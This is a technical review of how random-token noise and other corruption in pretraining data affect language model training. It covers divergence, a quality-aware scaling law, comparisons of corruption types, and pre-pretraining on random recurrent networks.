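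Normalisation does not prevent every kind of divergence either. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, used it in all their runs and still saw some collapse. They trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the usual recommendation for that size. At high learning rates, a run could train normally for most of its length and then deteriorate permanently. The problem here was in the output logits, the scores from which the model computes the probability of each possible next token. As these scores grew, computing them with 16-bit numbers introduced larger rounding errors. Computing the final layer with 32-bit numbers kept training stable for as long as they ran it. Runs as short as Zhang and colleagues' are unlikely to show whether noisy data triggers this late failure.

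### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models are now mixtures of experts. Each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. This design might be especially vulnerable to noise, because the router could send most of the random tokens to the same expert. That expert would in effect be a small model training on extremely noisy data, and it might destabilise the rest.

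Zhang and colleagues built mixture-of-experts models with 16 experts in each layer, two of which process any given token. They made the experts half the usual size, so that each token passes through as many parameters as in an ordinary model. At 472 million, 1.3 billion and 2.8 billion active parameters, these models diverged about as often as ordinary ones, both with and without an extra penalty that keeps the router's scores small.

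They then looked inside a 1.3-billion-parameter mixture that had diverged at 35% noise. Some experts received a larger share of noise than others, but their outputs were no larger. The correlation between an expert's share of noise and the size of its output averaged −0.009 over the model's ten layers. This average could hide positive correlations in some layers and negative ones in others, and each layer's correlation is imprecise because it covers only 16 experts. The similar divergence rates are stronger evidence that mixtures are no more fragile.

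In the same experiment, whether training diverged depended partly on chance. Of four runs that differed only in their random seed, two diverged.

### Guesses about few-token noise

It is still unclear why noise drawn from only a few tokens should be worse. One reason may be that those tokens become very common. At 55% noise, each of five noise tokens makes up 11% of the training data, about twice the share that "the" has in English. If the noise is drawn from the full vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each accounts for only about three in a million. Updates from a few common tokens might keep pushing the parameters in the same direction, while updates from many different tokens would partly cancel out.

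The model might also be learning to ignore the noise. Five recurring tokens are easy to recognise, and a model that ignores them can still use the original text. To ignore them, it has to give real tokens much higher attention logits than noise tokens. *QUEST* (2026), which proposes another way to control attention, describes how such a preference can reinforce itself. When a token's information helps reduce the loss, its key grows longer, and so do the queries that use it. The longer key then draws attention away from other tokens, which contribute less to later updates.

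This second idea would also help explain why insertion is worse than overwriting. Insertion keeps all of the original text, so skipping the noise helps the model more. It also separates neighbouring words by unpredictable distances, so the model can't find the previous word just by looking back one place and has to recognise it by its content. However, a difference of about 10 between logits is already enough to ignore a noise token almost completely, so the benefit of skipping noise can't by itself explain logits of 1,800 unless they keep growing long after the growth has stopped being useful.

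Researchers could test the two explanations against each other by keeping the total amount of noise and the number of noise tokens fixed, but choosing tokens that are already common in real text, which would make them harder to recognise as noise. If divergences became rarer, that would favour the second explanation. The finding that the choice of tokens hardly matters is already some evidence against it, but how strong depends on how different the chosen sets were.

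### How far the results apply

Zhang and colleagues trained their basic model at a high learning rate and without query-key normalisation. Both choices make divergences easier to study, because a model already close to diverging needs little noise to do so. They also make the results a poor estimate of how often noise ruins real training runs. Wortsman and colleagues found that, without this normalisation, the highest learning rate at which a model trains stably falls as the model grows. Noise may lower that limit further, and a team using a lower learning rate might then never notice. Query-key normalisation is also now common, and Tao and colleagues name OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 among the models that use it.

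Many of the tests also used far more noise than a filtered corpus is likely to contain. The 540-million-parameter model had no failures at 30% noise. The result at 5% noise is more worrying because the largest language models have many more than 35 layers, but that result comes from the unnormalised design.

Training never collapsed in the GPT-2 experiment, which fits these results. Ru and colleagues used at most 20% noise, drew most of it almost evenly from the full vocabulary and kept it apart from real text. Their main models had only 12 layers, and they tested the larger, deeper GPT-2 at only 5% noise. They report just one run for each combination of model and noise. Even if 15% of such runs diverged, a single run would have an 85% chance of not diverging. Their finding that random noise doesn't make training collapse therefore holds for their set-up but not as a general rule.

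Generalising in the other direction would be just as wrong. Guo and colleagues mention boilerplate and formatting errors in web text, then cite this work as evidence that "such noise" can destabilise training. But these experiments used only random tokens as noise, whereas boilerplate is fluent, repetitive and easy to predict.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) provides some evidence from real data. When the loss or gradients suddenly spiked while OLMo 2, an open language model, was being trained, many of the batches involved contained long passages that repeated the same short pattern. The developers removed every document in which a pattern of 1 to 13 tokens occurred at least 32 times in a row, and made the training program ignore any such passages that remained. Spikes became rarer, although the gradients still grew slowly during training.

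Like few-token noise, these passages contain few different tokens, but they are perfectly predictable once the pattern has started. Five tokens in random order would almost never repeat a pattern 32 times. The passages were also not enough to cause a spike by themselves. The same passage could set off a spike in a large model but not in a smaller one, or stop doing so after the developers reshuffled the data, and similar passages appeared in batches that caused no spike.

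Chen and colleagues likewise found that skipping the batches that triggered sudden spikes only delayed the next ones, even when they also restored the optimizer to its earlier state. The model itself was already partly unstable, so another batch soon triggered a spike.

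## Half the tokens swapped in some documents: a scaling law for data quality

A team with a partly damaged corpus can either clean it or collect more text. To choose, the team needs to know how much clean text the damaged corpus is worth. Subramanyam and colleagues tried to estimate this with a formula that predicts a model's loss on clean text from the amount and quality of its training data.

### The formula

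When researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, the final losses lie close to a smooth curve. A formula for that curve is called a scaling law. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to their results. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little text.

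Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and re-estimated the constants. Chinchilla, the model the law is usually named after, has 70 billion parameters (N) and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (D). With the new constants, its predicted loss is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075, or about 1.97 nats. Doubling the training text would shrink only the last term, by 22%.

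Subramanyam and colleagues add a quality score, Q, to the data term:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

Q is the undamaged share of the corpus. A clean corpus has a Q of 1, which reduces the scaling law to the Chinchilla law, and a corpus with half its samples damaged has a Q of 0.5. The larger γ is, the more a given amount of damage raises the loss.

### 126 training runs

For language modelling, they used C4, a filtered public web crawl whose documents average about 400 tokens. They replaced half the tokens with random ones in 0, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 or 50% of the documents. The corpus stayed the same size, so corrupted documents replaced clean ones.

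They did this for corpora of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens. They ran each combination of size and damage three times on different draws from C4, for 63 runs in total. The model was a small version of Llama 3 with eight layers. Its published dimensions imply about 99 million parameters, two thirds of them in the table that turns tokens into vectors.

A second set of 63 runs trained a 133-million-parameter model to translate from English to German, using 500,000, 1 million or 2 million sentence pairs. To damage a pair, they replaced half its tokens, in both languages, with the padding token that programs use to fill empty space, rather than with random tokens.

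### How well the formula fits

With model size fixed, A/N^α is a constant, so the fit absorbs it into E. For language modelling the result is

L = 3.439 + 1,442/(D^0.396 Q^0.401).

D is measured in tokens here. For the clean corpus of about 1.03 billion tokens, the data term is 0.390 and the predicted loss is 3.83 nats, against a measured 3.82. At Q = 0.5, the data term grows by a factor of 2^0.401, or 1.32, which adds 0.125 nats. The last column below shows the results of the same calculation for all three corpora. The measured losses are averages of three runs.

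| Training tokens | Loss, clean corpus | Loss, half the documents damaged | Measured rise | Rise from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 4.403 | 4.701 | 0.298 | 0.311 |
| 1 billion | 3.824 | 3.953 | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| 10 billion | 3.582 | 3.669 | 0.087 | 0.050 |

The formula works well for the two smaller corpora but underestimates the damage in the largest by more than 40%. Subramanyam and colleagues treat γ as a property of the task that is stable across corpus sizes, but the 10-billion-token runs are evidence against this.

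### Effective data

For translation, the fit gives a β of 0.250 and a γ of 0.173. Because γ is well below 1 in both tasks, Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that the effective amount of data shrinks more slowly than its quality. Learning theory, they say, typically predicts an exponent of at least 1 instead. They suggest that language is redundant enough for a model to learn from partly corrupted text.

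However, γ is not the exponent for effective data. They define effective data as the amount D·g(Q) that takes the place of D in the ordinary scaling law, where g(Q) is some function of quality. The data term can be rewritten in that form:

B/(D^β Q^γ) = B/(D·Q^(γ/β))^β

Effective data is therefore D·Q^(γ/β). The ratio γ/β is about 1.01 for language modelling and 0.69 for translation. Subramanyam and colleagues do not calculate it, but a proof in their appendix sets γ equal to β times the exponent for usable information, which makes the ratio equal to that exponent.

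A γ below 1 is weak evidence of robustness. If damaged documents were worthless, a corpus with half its documents damaged would be worth exactly half as much, and γ would equal β. In language modelling β is only about 0.4, so γ could reach 1 only if damaged documents did a lot of harm.

The ratio also gives a value for each damaged document. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, value repeated and paraphrased text by asking what fraction η of a fresh token each extra token is worth. Applied to damaged text, the same idea gives

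effective data = Q·D + η·(1 − Q)·D.

At Q = 0.5, a ratio of 1.01 makes effective data 49.6% of D. The clean half alone accounts for 50%, so η is about −0.01, meaning a half-swapped document added roughly nothing. For translation, effective data is 62% of D, so each damaged pair was worth about 24% of a clean one.

A document with half its words intact can be worthless for training because most of its word sequences are broken. If each token has an even chance of being swapped, only a quarter of neighbouring pairs survive, and only one in 16 runs of four tokens. The model can still learn which words occur in the same document, but very little grammar or phrasing is left to learn from.

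The language-modelling result also agrees with one theory that Subramanyam and colleagues discuss, which gives an exponent of 1 for measurements with random error. They also discuss a theory about randomly flipped yes-or-no labels, in which effective data falls as (2Q − 1)² and reaches zero at Q = 0.5, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. That theory fits these experiments poorly because the damage is concentrated in some documents and the others remain fully usable.

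### Checking against the clean runs

The clean runs allow a check that doesn't depend on γ. The three clean losses determine a curve of the form E + B/D^β, which predicts a loss of 3.95 nats for about 500 million clean tokens. This is the same as the loss measured on 1 billion tokens with half the documents damaged. At this size, damaging half the documents seems to have raised the loss only as much as removing them would have.

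At 10 billion tokens, the damaged documents made the models worse. The curve predicts a loss of 3.63 for 5 billion clean tokens alone, but the models trained on that much clean text plus the damaged documents had a loss of 3.67, which the curve predicts for only about 3.5 billion clean tokens.

A curve through three points is not very reliable, and training on the smallest corpus used batches one eighth the size of the others, which could have distorted the curve. But a simpler estimate supports the same conclusion. If clean loss fell in a straight line with the logarithm of corpus size between 1 and 10 billion tokens, it would be 3.655 at 5 billion. The true clean loss should be lower, because the benefit of more text diminishes as the corpus grows. All three damaged runs had higher losses, between 3.667 and 3.673, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

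As with Ru and colleagues' separate noise sequences, uncertainty about which documents are damaged can explain almost none of the extra harm, at most about 0.002 nats per token for an ideal model. A more likely reason is that the model was too small to learn from both kinds of text without some loss of performance. At 10 billion tokens, it had about 100 tokens per parameter, five times the ratio that makes the best use of computing power under Besiroglu and colleagues' law. A larger model might not have had this problem, but Subramanyam and colleagues did not train one.

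### Why blanks did less harm in translation

Damaged pairs clearly had some value in translation. Training on 1 million clean pairs gave a loss of 1.571. Adding 1 million half-blanked pairs reduced it to 1.466, while adding 1 million clean pairs instead reduced it to 1.356, so the damaged pairs brought about half the benefit. But when the starting set was 500,000 clean pairs, adding 500,000 damaged pairs brought only a fifth of the benefit of adding 500,000 clean ones. The larger runs used batches twice as big, which may account for part of the difference.

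Subramanyam and colleagues suggest that a half-blanked pair still shows which words correspond in the two languages, whereas random tokens mislead the model. Another possible reason is that their training program left padding out of the loss, as such programs often do, so the model never had to predict the blanks.

The blanks' predictability alone may not explain the result. Yuan and colleagues replaced 10% of tokens and found that random and predictable replacements did similar damage when the model had to both predict them and use them as context. But their predictable replacements were plausible words, and a blank is much easier to recognise as damage. Comparing the two tasks can't settle this, because the corpus, model and type of damage also differed.

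### How firm the exponents are

Scaling-law exponents are hard to estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues used 240 runs, and their estimate of β still has a standard error of 0.02. Subramanyam and colleagues have only three corpus sizes per task, and in translation the largest is four times the smallest. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that a single fit can mislead. For each of four published sets of training runs, they found formulas that fitted at least as well as the one the standard method produced. When the formulas were extended to larger models, their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

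The ratio γ/β seems steadier than its parts. A different fitting method more than doubles E for translation, from 0.067 to 0.147, but moves the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.70 for translation and from 1.01 to 0.98 for language modelling. The choice of test text matters more. When Subramanyam and colleagues tested the language models on text from outside C4, the ratio was 0.86, which would make a damaged document worth about a tenth of a clean one.

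They also propose γ as an index of robustness, with lower values meaning a more resilient model. But γ also depends on how well the model has trained. It was 0.396 at the main learning rate of 0.001, 0.394 at 0.0003, and 0.037 at 0.00001, a rate so low that the model was badly undertrained. The undertrained model therefore counts as the most robust by this index, probably because it had learned so little from clean text that losing some of that text made hardly any difference.

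### Whether more data makes up for noise

In the quality-aware law, E does not depend on Q, so the cost of noise disappears as the corpus grows. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, had already found a case where it would not. They trained translation models on up to 512 million sentence pairs and fitted the loss with

L = a(1/D + C)^p,

which approaches aC^p as D grows. They then added noise to either the source sentences or the target sentences by randomising 10% of the characters, deleting 15% of the words and mismatching 10% of the pairs. The same exponent p fitted the clean and noisy data, but the loss that remains with unlimited data changed. Their constants put it at 0.87 nats without noise, 1.00 with noise in the source and 1.98 with noise in the target.

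That noise reached nearly every sentence, so a model trained on noisy targets had to assign some probability to errors everywhere. Subramanyam and colleagues left at least half of their documents untouched, which should make the lasting harm much smaller. Still, the unexpectedly large rise at 10 billion tokens could be an early sign of lasting harm.

Adding data also helps less if the new data is noisier than the existing data. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (2025) studies this case in theory and in training runs where each new portion of the corpus contains more masked or random tokens. The theory predicts that loss falls more slowly if the average noise rate rises gently, and that noise keeps the loss from falling below a fixed level if the rate rises in proportion to the amount of data.

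### One number for quality

The exponent depends on whether Q counts documents or tokens. When half the documents are damaged, a quarter of all tokens are random, so Q is 0.5 by documents but 0.75 by tokens. Effective data for language modelling is about half of D under either count, so the exponent must be 2.4 when Q counts tokens. For translation, it is about 1.7. Effective data therefore shrinks faster than quality in both tasks when quality is measured by tokens.

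To show that their noise resembles real degradation, Subramanyam and colleagues used another model to turn documents into vectors and compared the clean and damaged versions. Average similarity fell almost in a straight line as Q fell. But any kind of damage would produce this result. If a share 1 − Q of the documents is damaged and the rest are unchanged, average similarity across the corpus has to fall in proportion to the damaged share.

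A single number doesn't seem to capture real differences in data quality. Under the quality-aware law, the corpus with the higher Q gives a lower loss at every model size and for every amount of text. But in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of a web corpus that they had filtered, deduplicated or rewritten, and found that the best version depended on the scale of training. The treatments changed the exponents of the scaling law as well as its other constants.

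In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sort web documents into six groups using automatic quality scores. They estimate how much information each group provides from 27 training runs, allowing for repetition, instead of fixing the value of each quality level in advance. Their formula predicted the losses of models with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion training tokens, with an average error of 0.15%. Their models varied in size and had at least 252 million parameters, so this test is much broader than the 126 runs with swapped and blanked tokens. However, it measures the value of real documents, not the effect of a known amount of damage.

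## Sample, token and span corruption compared in one experiment

The experiments so far differ in their models, corpora and training lengths as well as their noise, so it is hard to compare kinds of damage. Guo and colleagues damaged the same corpus in three ways and kept the rest of the training the same. Their basic model has 160 million parameters and follows Pythia, a public series of language models built for research. They trained it on C4 for 10,000 steps, with 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step. Their main purpose was to test a remedy, which was to train the model on artificial sequences for a few minutes before any training on real text.

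### What survives each kind of damage

With whole-sequence noise at a rate of 50%, a batch of 32 contains 16 real sequences on average. The real sequences are intact, so every token in them still has its full context.

Shuffling within windows of 32 tokens doesn't change how often each token appears in the corpus. To reach 10% damage, the program has to shuffle seven of a sequence's 64 windows, or 10.9% of its tokens. On average, a shuffled token moves about 11 places, and only about one of a window's 31 neighbouring pairs survives. The model can still learn which words occur together in a passage, but it learns almost no grammar from these windows.

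Shuffled text is also much more predictable than random tokens. A window of 32 tokens has at most 32! possible orders, and ln(32!) is about 81.6 nats, or 2.5 nats per token. Shuffling therefore raises the lowest achievable loss by at most about 2.5 nats per token. For uniform noise, the lowest achievable loss is 10.8 nats per token, whatever the original text was.

Overwritten spans are 5 to 20 tokens long and can overlap. About 17 spans damage 10% of a sequence, leaving stretches of real text that average about 120 tokens. Damaging half the sequence takes about 113 spans and leaves stretches averaging only 18 tokens. At that level, fewer than one in 200 undamaged tokens has 100 undamaged tokens directly before it. The model can attend across the gaps, but it hardly ever trains on a long unbroken passage.

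Training on damaged text also makes a model assign some probability to damage, which raises its loss on clean text. The last column below shows how large this increase is for an ideal model when half the tokens are damaged.

| Damage to half the tokens | What survives | What is lost | Extra loss from hedging (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sequences replaced | Half the sequences, complete | The other half | 0.0003 |
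| Windows shuffled | All the tokens, near their original places | Word order in half the windows | 0.02 |
| Spans overwritten | Short fragments of every sequence | Half the tokens and nearly all long passages | 0.06 |

With whole sequences, the model has to allow for a 50% chance of noise once every 2,048 tokens, which adds 0.69 nats to the loss over the whole sequence. With shuffling, it has to allow for that chance once every 32 tokens, if it can detect where the windows begin. With spans, there is about a 5.5% chance at each real token that a span will start next, which adds −ln(1 − 0.055), or about 0.06 nats, per real token. Per token, all three increases are far smaller than the 0.69 nats that random tokens scattered singly could add at the same noise rate.

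A real model also has to learn English from whatever text is left, and half a corpus is a lot to lose.

### Missing text or harmful noise

Guo and colleagues trained models with whole-sequence noise for 10,000 steps and, in a separate set of runs, for 20,000. These are the average losses on clean C4 text over three runs:

| Noise rate | Loss after 10,000 steps | Loss after 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
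| 0% | 3.627 | 3.506 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.529 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.582 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.656 |

In the shorter runs, 50% noise raised the loss by 0.191 nats, which raises perplexity by 21%. The three runs at that noise rate had a standard deviation of 0.017, so chance can't explain the rise.

Here, 10% noise raised the loss by about 0.03 nats, as much as 20% noise did in Ru and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that Ru and colleagues' noise replaced text that the model had already seen many times. Guo and colleagues' noise replaced new text, because C4 is far larger than the 655 million tokens that each of their shorter runs used.

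Guo and colleagues do not separate displacement from the harm done by the noise itself, but their longer runs allow a rough estimate. A model trained for 20,000 steps with 50% noise sees about as much clean text as one trained for 10,000 steps without noise. The noisy run had a loss of 3.656 and the clean run 3.627. This gap of 0.029 nats is 15% of the original 0.191, so most of the apparent damage seems to come from missing clean text.

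The same method gives estimates for the other noise rates. Doubling the amount of clean text lowered the loss by 0.121 nats. If the loss falls linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text, the expected loss is 3.568 after 14,000 steps on clean text and 3.524 after 18,000. A model sees these amounts of clean text in 20,000 steps at 30% and 10% noise, respectively.

| Noise rate, 20,000 steps | Total rise in loss | Rise from missing text | Remainder |
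|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 30% | 0.076 | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| 50% | 0.150 | 0.121 | 0.029 |

Missing text accounts for about four fifths of the rise at every noise rate. The estimates for the rest of the rise at 10% and 30% are probably a few thousandths too small, because real loss curves flatten as training gets longer.

The comparison at 50% noise needs no such assumption, but the noisy model made twice as many updates as the clean one, with about 16 real sequences in each instead of 32, and its learning rate fell more slowly. The extra updates may have helped it, in which case the noise did more than 0.029 nats of harm. A better control would be a model trained on clean text for 20,000 steps with 16 sequences in each.

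The shorter runs provide another check. With 50% noise, a model in these runs gets only 5,000 steps' worth of clean text. Cutting the clean text from 20,000 steps' worth to 10,000 raised the loss by 0.121 nats. Halving it again should raise the loss by at least as much, because loss falls fastest early in training. The missing clean text therefore explains at least 63% of the 0.191-nat rise.

Peng and Jin's scattered wrong targets raised the loss by 0.72 nats at the same noise rate, also with the amount of clean data held constant. That is about 25 times the remainder here. Their model and corpus were different too, but a gap this large fits the theory that a model can ignore noise with little harm to its performance when the noise arrives in separate sequences.

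The cause of the remaining 0.029 nats, about 100 times the amount hedging would add to an ideal model's loss, is less clear. Updates on random sequences may disturb what the model has learned from real text. Guo and colleagues also use gradient clipping, so noise that makes the total gradient larger could shrink the useful part of the update.

### Training on random networks first

Pre-training normally starts from random parameters. Guo and colleagues first trained the model for 500 steps on artificial sequences, a stage they call pre-pre-training. They then kept the parameters, restarted the learning-rate schedule and trained on the noisy corpus as usual. At this size, the extra stage takes about five minutes and the main training takes an hour.

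The sequences come from 1,000 recurrent neural networks, which process tokens one at a time and carry information forward in a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. Each network has random parameters and never receives any training. It generates a sequence of 2,048 tokens by repeating two calculations:

h_t = A·e + W·h_{t−1}

logits = C·h_t

Here e marks which token came last, and A, W and C are fixed random matrices. The first line mixes the latest token into the hidden state, and the second turns the state into a score for each of 50,304 tokens. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, the program draws the next token, and the cycle repeats. Guo and colleagues scale W so that the influence of old tokens fades by roughly 10% per step, leaving about a tenth after 22 steps.

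The sequences are meaningless, but each token depends on the ones before it. Training a model to find these dependencies is intended to help it find those in real text, even when much of the corpus is noise.

Taken literally, though, the published settings would make the sequences almost random. The entries of A have a standard deviation of 1/√50,304, or about 0.0045. With the other settings, this gives the logits a standard deviation of about 0.01, so even the most likely token would be only about 4% more likely than average. A model could learn almost nothing from such sequences. But the number of networks and the size of their hidden states both affected the results, which would be odd if the sequences contained almost no structure. The experiments probably used a larger scale than the one described.

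At 10% noise, a single network gave no benefit, with a loss of 3.661 against 3.658 without the extra stage. The loss was 3.631 with 100 networks and 3.623 with 1,000. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model learns the quirks of one network but something more general from many. Hidden states of 16 to 64 numbers generally worked best, while much larger ones lost most of the benefit, perhaps because their sequences were too hard to learn.

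### Other kinds of first stage

Any extra training might help by bringing the parameters into a reasonable range, so Guo and colleagues compared the recurrent networks with several alternatives of the same length, including random tokens and more text from C4.

They also tried an artificial bracket language from *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025). Every opening bracket must have a matching closing bracket later, but pairs of different types can cross, as in ([{])}. To predict which brackets can close, a model has to keep track of those still open. Hu and colleagues found that starting training with 500 steps of this language lowered a 160-million-parameter model's loss on clean C4, while starting with random strings raised it.

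This is how much each first stage lowered the final loss in Guo and colleagues' 10,000-step runs:

| First stage | 0% noise | 10% noise | 30% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| Bracket language | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| More C4 text | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| Recurrent networks | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.057 |

The recurrent networks were best at every noise rate. They also gave the largest gains with shuffled windows, overwritten spans and real low-quality web text. At 50% noise, random tokens brought almost half as much improvement as the recurrent networks, although Guo and colleagues describe them as staying close to the baseline there. The 50% figures all depend on the same three baseline runs, which varied more than the others, so they could easily all be 0.01 too high or too low.

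In another control, Guo and colleagues tested what kind of structure matters. They counted how often single tokens, pairs and triples occurred in a sample of the recurrent networks' output, then generated new sequences with the same statistics. These imitations preserve short-range patterns but lose longer ones. At 50% noise, the original sample lowered the loss by 0.052 nats. The imitation based on single tokens lowered it by 0.014, the one based on triples by 0.005, and the one based on pairs not at all. The benefit therefore seems to depend on patterns longer than three tokens.

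### How much of the gain is noise tolerance

The recurrent stage lowered the loss by 0.024 nats even when the corpus contained no noise. That is 42% of the gain at 50% noise, and it can't be due to noise tolerance. The rest of the gain might not be either, because a model trained with 50% noise gets only half as much real text, and a head start lowers the loss more early in training, when the loss is still falling quickly.

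Comparing models that have seen the same amount of clean text removes most of this problem. The recurrent stage had lowered the loss by 0.024 nats after 10,000 steps without noise, and by 0.031 nats after 20,000 steps with 50% noise. Only the difference of 0.007 nats might reflect better tolerance of noise, and it is hardly larger than the variation between runs.

The results of longer training support the same conclusion. The gain at 50% noise was 0.033 nats larger than the gain at 0% after 10,000 steps, but only 0.010 larger after 20,000. Guo and colleagues conclude that the first stage makes models more robust to noise, and it does lower the loss on clean text after noisy training. But most of the improvement seems to be a general head start that a team with a perfectly clean corpus would also get.

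The effect seems to be larger in a model with 1 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues trained this model for 1,000 steps on artificial sequences (65 million tokens), then for 25,000 steps on C4 with up to 15% noise. It reached the baseline's final loss with up to 49% fewer C4 tokens. Counting the artificial tokens reduces this saving to about 45%. Hu and colleagues, who counted the first stage in their calculation, had reported a 33% saving with the bracket language for a model of the same size on clean text.

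These 1-billion-parameter models were trained on about 1.6 tokens per parameter, less than a tenth of the ratio that makes the best use of computing power. A head start is likely to matter more in such short training than in a full-length run.

### Noisy tokens that attend to noisy tokens

To find out why the first stage helps, Guo and colleagues examined the models' attention. They replaced some tokens with random ones in clean text that the models had not seen. For each random token, they added up the share of its attention that went to earlier random tokens. For example, if half went to one real token and the rest to two random ones, the share was 50%. They then averaged this share over all the random tokens for each model.

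In models without the first stage, the average rose during training on a corpus with 30% noise. Guo and colleagues believe these models were learning to treat noise as a pattern, using some random tokens to predict others, which the researchers call noise self-modelling. Models that had trained on recurrent networks began with a higher average, but it fell below that of the other models within 2,000 steps and stayed there. The difference was greatest in layers 8 to 11, near the end of the model, and grew with the noise rate in training.

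The models paid more attention to noise at first, and this changed only during noisy training. That rules out the simple explanation that the artificial sequences teach a model to ignore noise before it has seen any.

It is much weaker evidence that attention between random tokens causes the damage. Uniform random tokens can't help predict one another, but they indicate that the passage is noise. A model that detects a random sequence can spread its predictions evenly there and keep its normal predictions for real text. Attention between random tokens could therefore help a model limit the damage.

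The test text also differed from the training data. In whole-sequence noise, every token before a random token is random too, so the model can attend only to noise at that point. The test text instead had random tokens scattered through real sentences, so a change in attention on it may reflect a general difference between the models rather than how they handled noise in training.

The measure also covers only attention from random tokens, whereas the clean loss depends on how a model predicts real tokens in passages without noise. To test for a causal link, researchers could block attention between random tokens in the relevant layers during training and see whether the clean loss improves.

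### Results on LAMBADA and PIQA

Guo and colleagues also tested the finished models on two standard benchmarks. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, which a reader can usually guess only from the whole passage. LAMBADA results are perplexities, so lower is better. In PIQA, a model chooses between two ways to complete a text about everyday physical tasks, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table compares models without a first stage to models that trained on recurrent networks first. The ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

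| Parameters | Noise rate | LAMBADA, no first stage | LAMBADA, recurrent | PIQA, no first stage (%) | PIQA, recurrent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0% | 405 ± 46 | 338 ± 39 | 60.5 ± 0.7 | 60.8 ± 0.6 |
| | 10% | 405 ± 43 | 361 ± 76 | 59.9 ± 0.5 | 60.5 ± 0.2 |
| | 30% | 489 ± 32 | 457 ± 63 | 59.6 ± 0.4 | 59.7 ± 0.7 |
| | 50% | 797 ± 72 | 590 ± 8 | 58.5 ± 0.7 | 59.2 ± 0.5 |
| 1 billion | 0% | 114 ± 6 | 77 ± 1 | 62.7 ± 0.5 | 64.2 ± 0.3 |
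| | 5% | 130 ± 4 | 83 ± 3 | 62.6 ± 0.2 | 64.1 ± 0.4 |
| | 10% | 142 ± 7 | 87 ± 2 | 61.7 ± 1.1 | 63.6 ± 0.1 |
| | 15% | 160 ± 5 | 94 ± 4 | 61.6 ± 0.7 | 63.2 ± 0.3 |

Noise damaged LAMBADA results far more than it raised the average loss. In the smaller model, 50% noise nearly doubled perplexity on LAMBADA but raised it by only 21% on C4. At 10% noise, LAMBADA results showed no damage, though the variation between runs could hide a moderate effect. The recurrent stage clearly helped the smaller model only at 50% noise. On PIQA, its gains were no larger than the differences between runs.

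The larger model gives clearer results. Without a first stage, 15% noise raised its LAMBADA perplexity by 40%. The rise was 23% with the recurrent stage and 27% with the bracket language. This is the best sign of real noise tolerance in the experiment, although the experiment doesn't compare models at equal amounts of clean text. PIQA shows no such tolerance. The recurrent stage raised accuracy by 1.5 points without noise and 1.6 points with 15% noise, so noise lowered accuracy by about the same amount with or without that stage.

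### Whether the head start lasts

Work on clean corpora gives reasons to doubt that the benefit would survive in a well-tuned, full-length training run. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used grids of cells that change according to random rules about their neighbours, instead of recurrent networks. They found that training on 164 million tokens from these grids improved later language modelling by up to 6%.

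Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of those experiments and got a similar result, a 5.4% reduction in perplexity. They then started the model's token embeddings from smaller random numbers. This change alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0%, and the artificial stage no longer helped, apparently because it had been making up for a poor starting point.

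In further experiments with a 336-million-parameter model, the grids and the bracket language still helped with only 50 or 100 million tokens of real text. With 1 billion tokens and the best initialisation, the benefit disappeared. Guo and colleagues' smaller models saw between about 330 and 655 million tokens of clean text in 10,000 steps, so some benefit might remain for them. Their larger models saw well over a billion. Stern and colleagues did not test recurrent networks or noisy corpora, so the noise-specific part of the benefit could behave differently.

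They also asked whether the artificial stage is worth its computing time. When they gave every method the same total computation, an artificial stage never gave a lower loss than training only on real text, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. In Guo and colleagues' set-up, the recurrent stage did seem worthwhile. It took 5% as many steps as the main training and lowered the clean-corpus loss by 0.024 nats, about as much as training 15% longer. But a better initialisation might have achieved the same improvement without the extra steps.

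Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) report more optimistic results in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They found that 500 steps of training on the bracket language raised the average score on ten benchmarks by more than a point in 3-billion-parameter models, even after 100 billion tokens of ordinary training. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average improvement was 0.6 points. They did not vary the initialisation, and they measured benchmark scores, whereas Stern and colleagues concentrated on loss.

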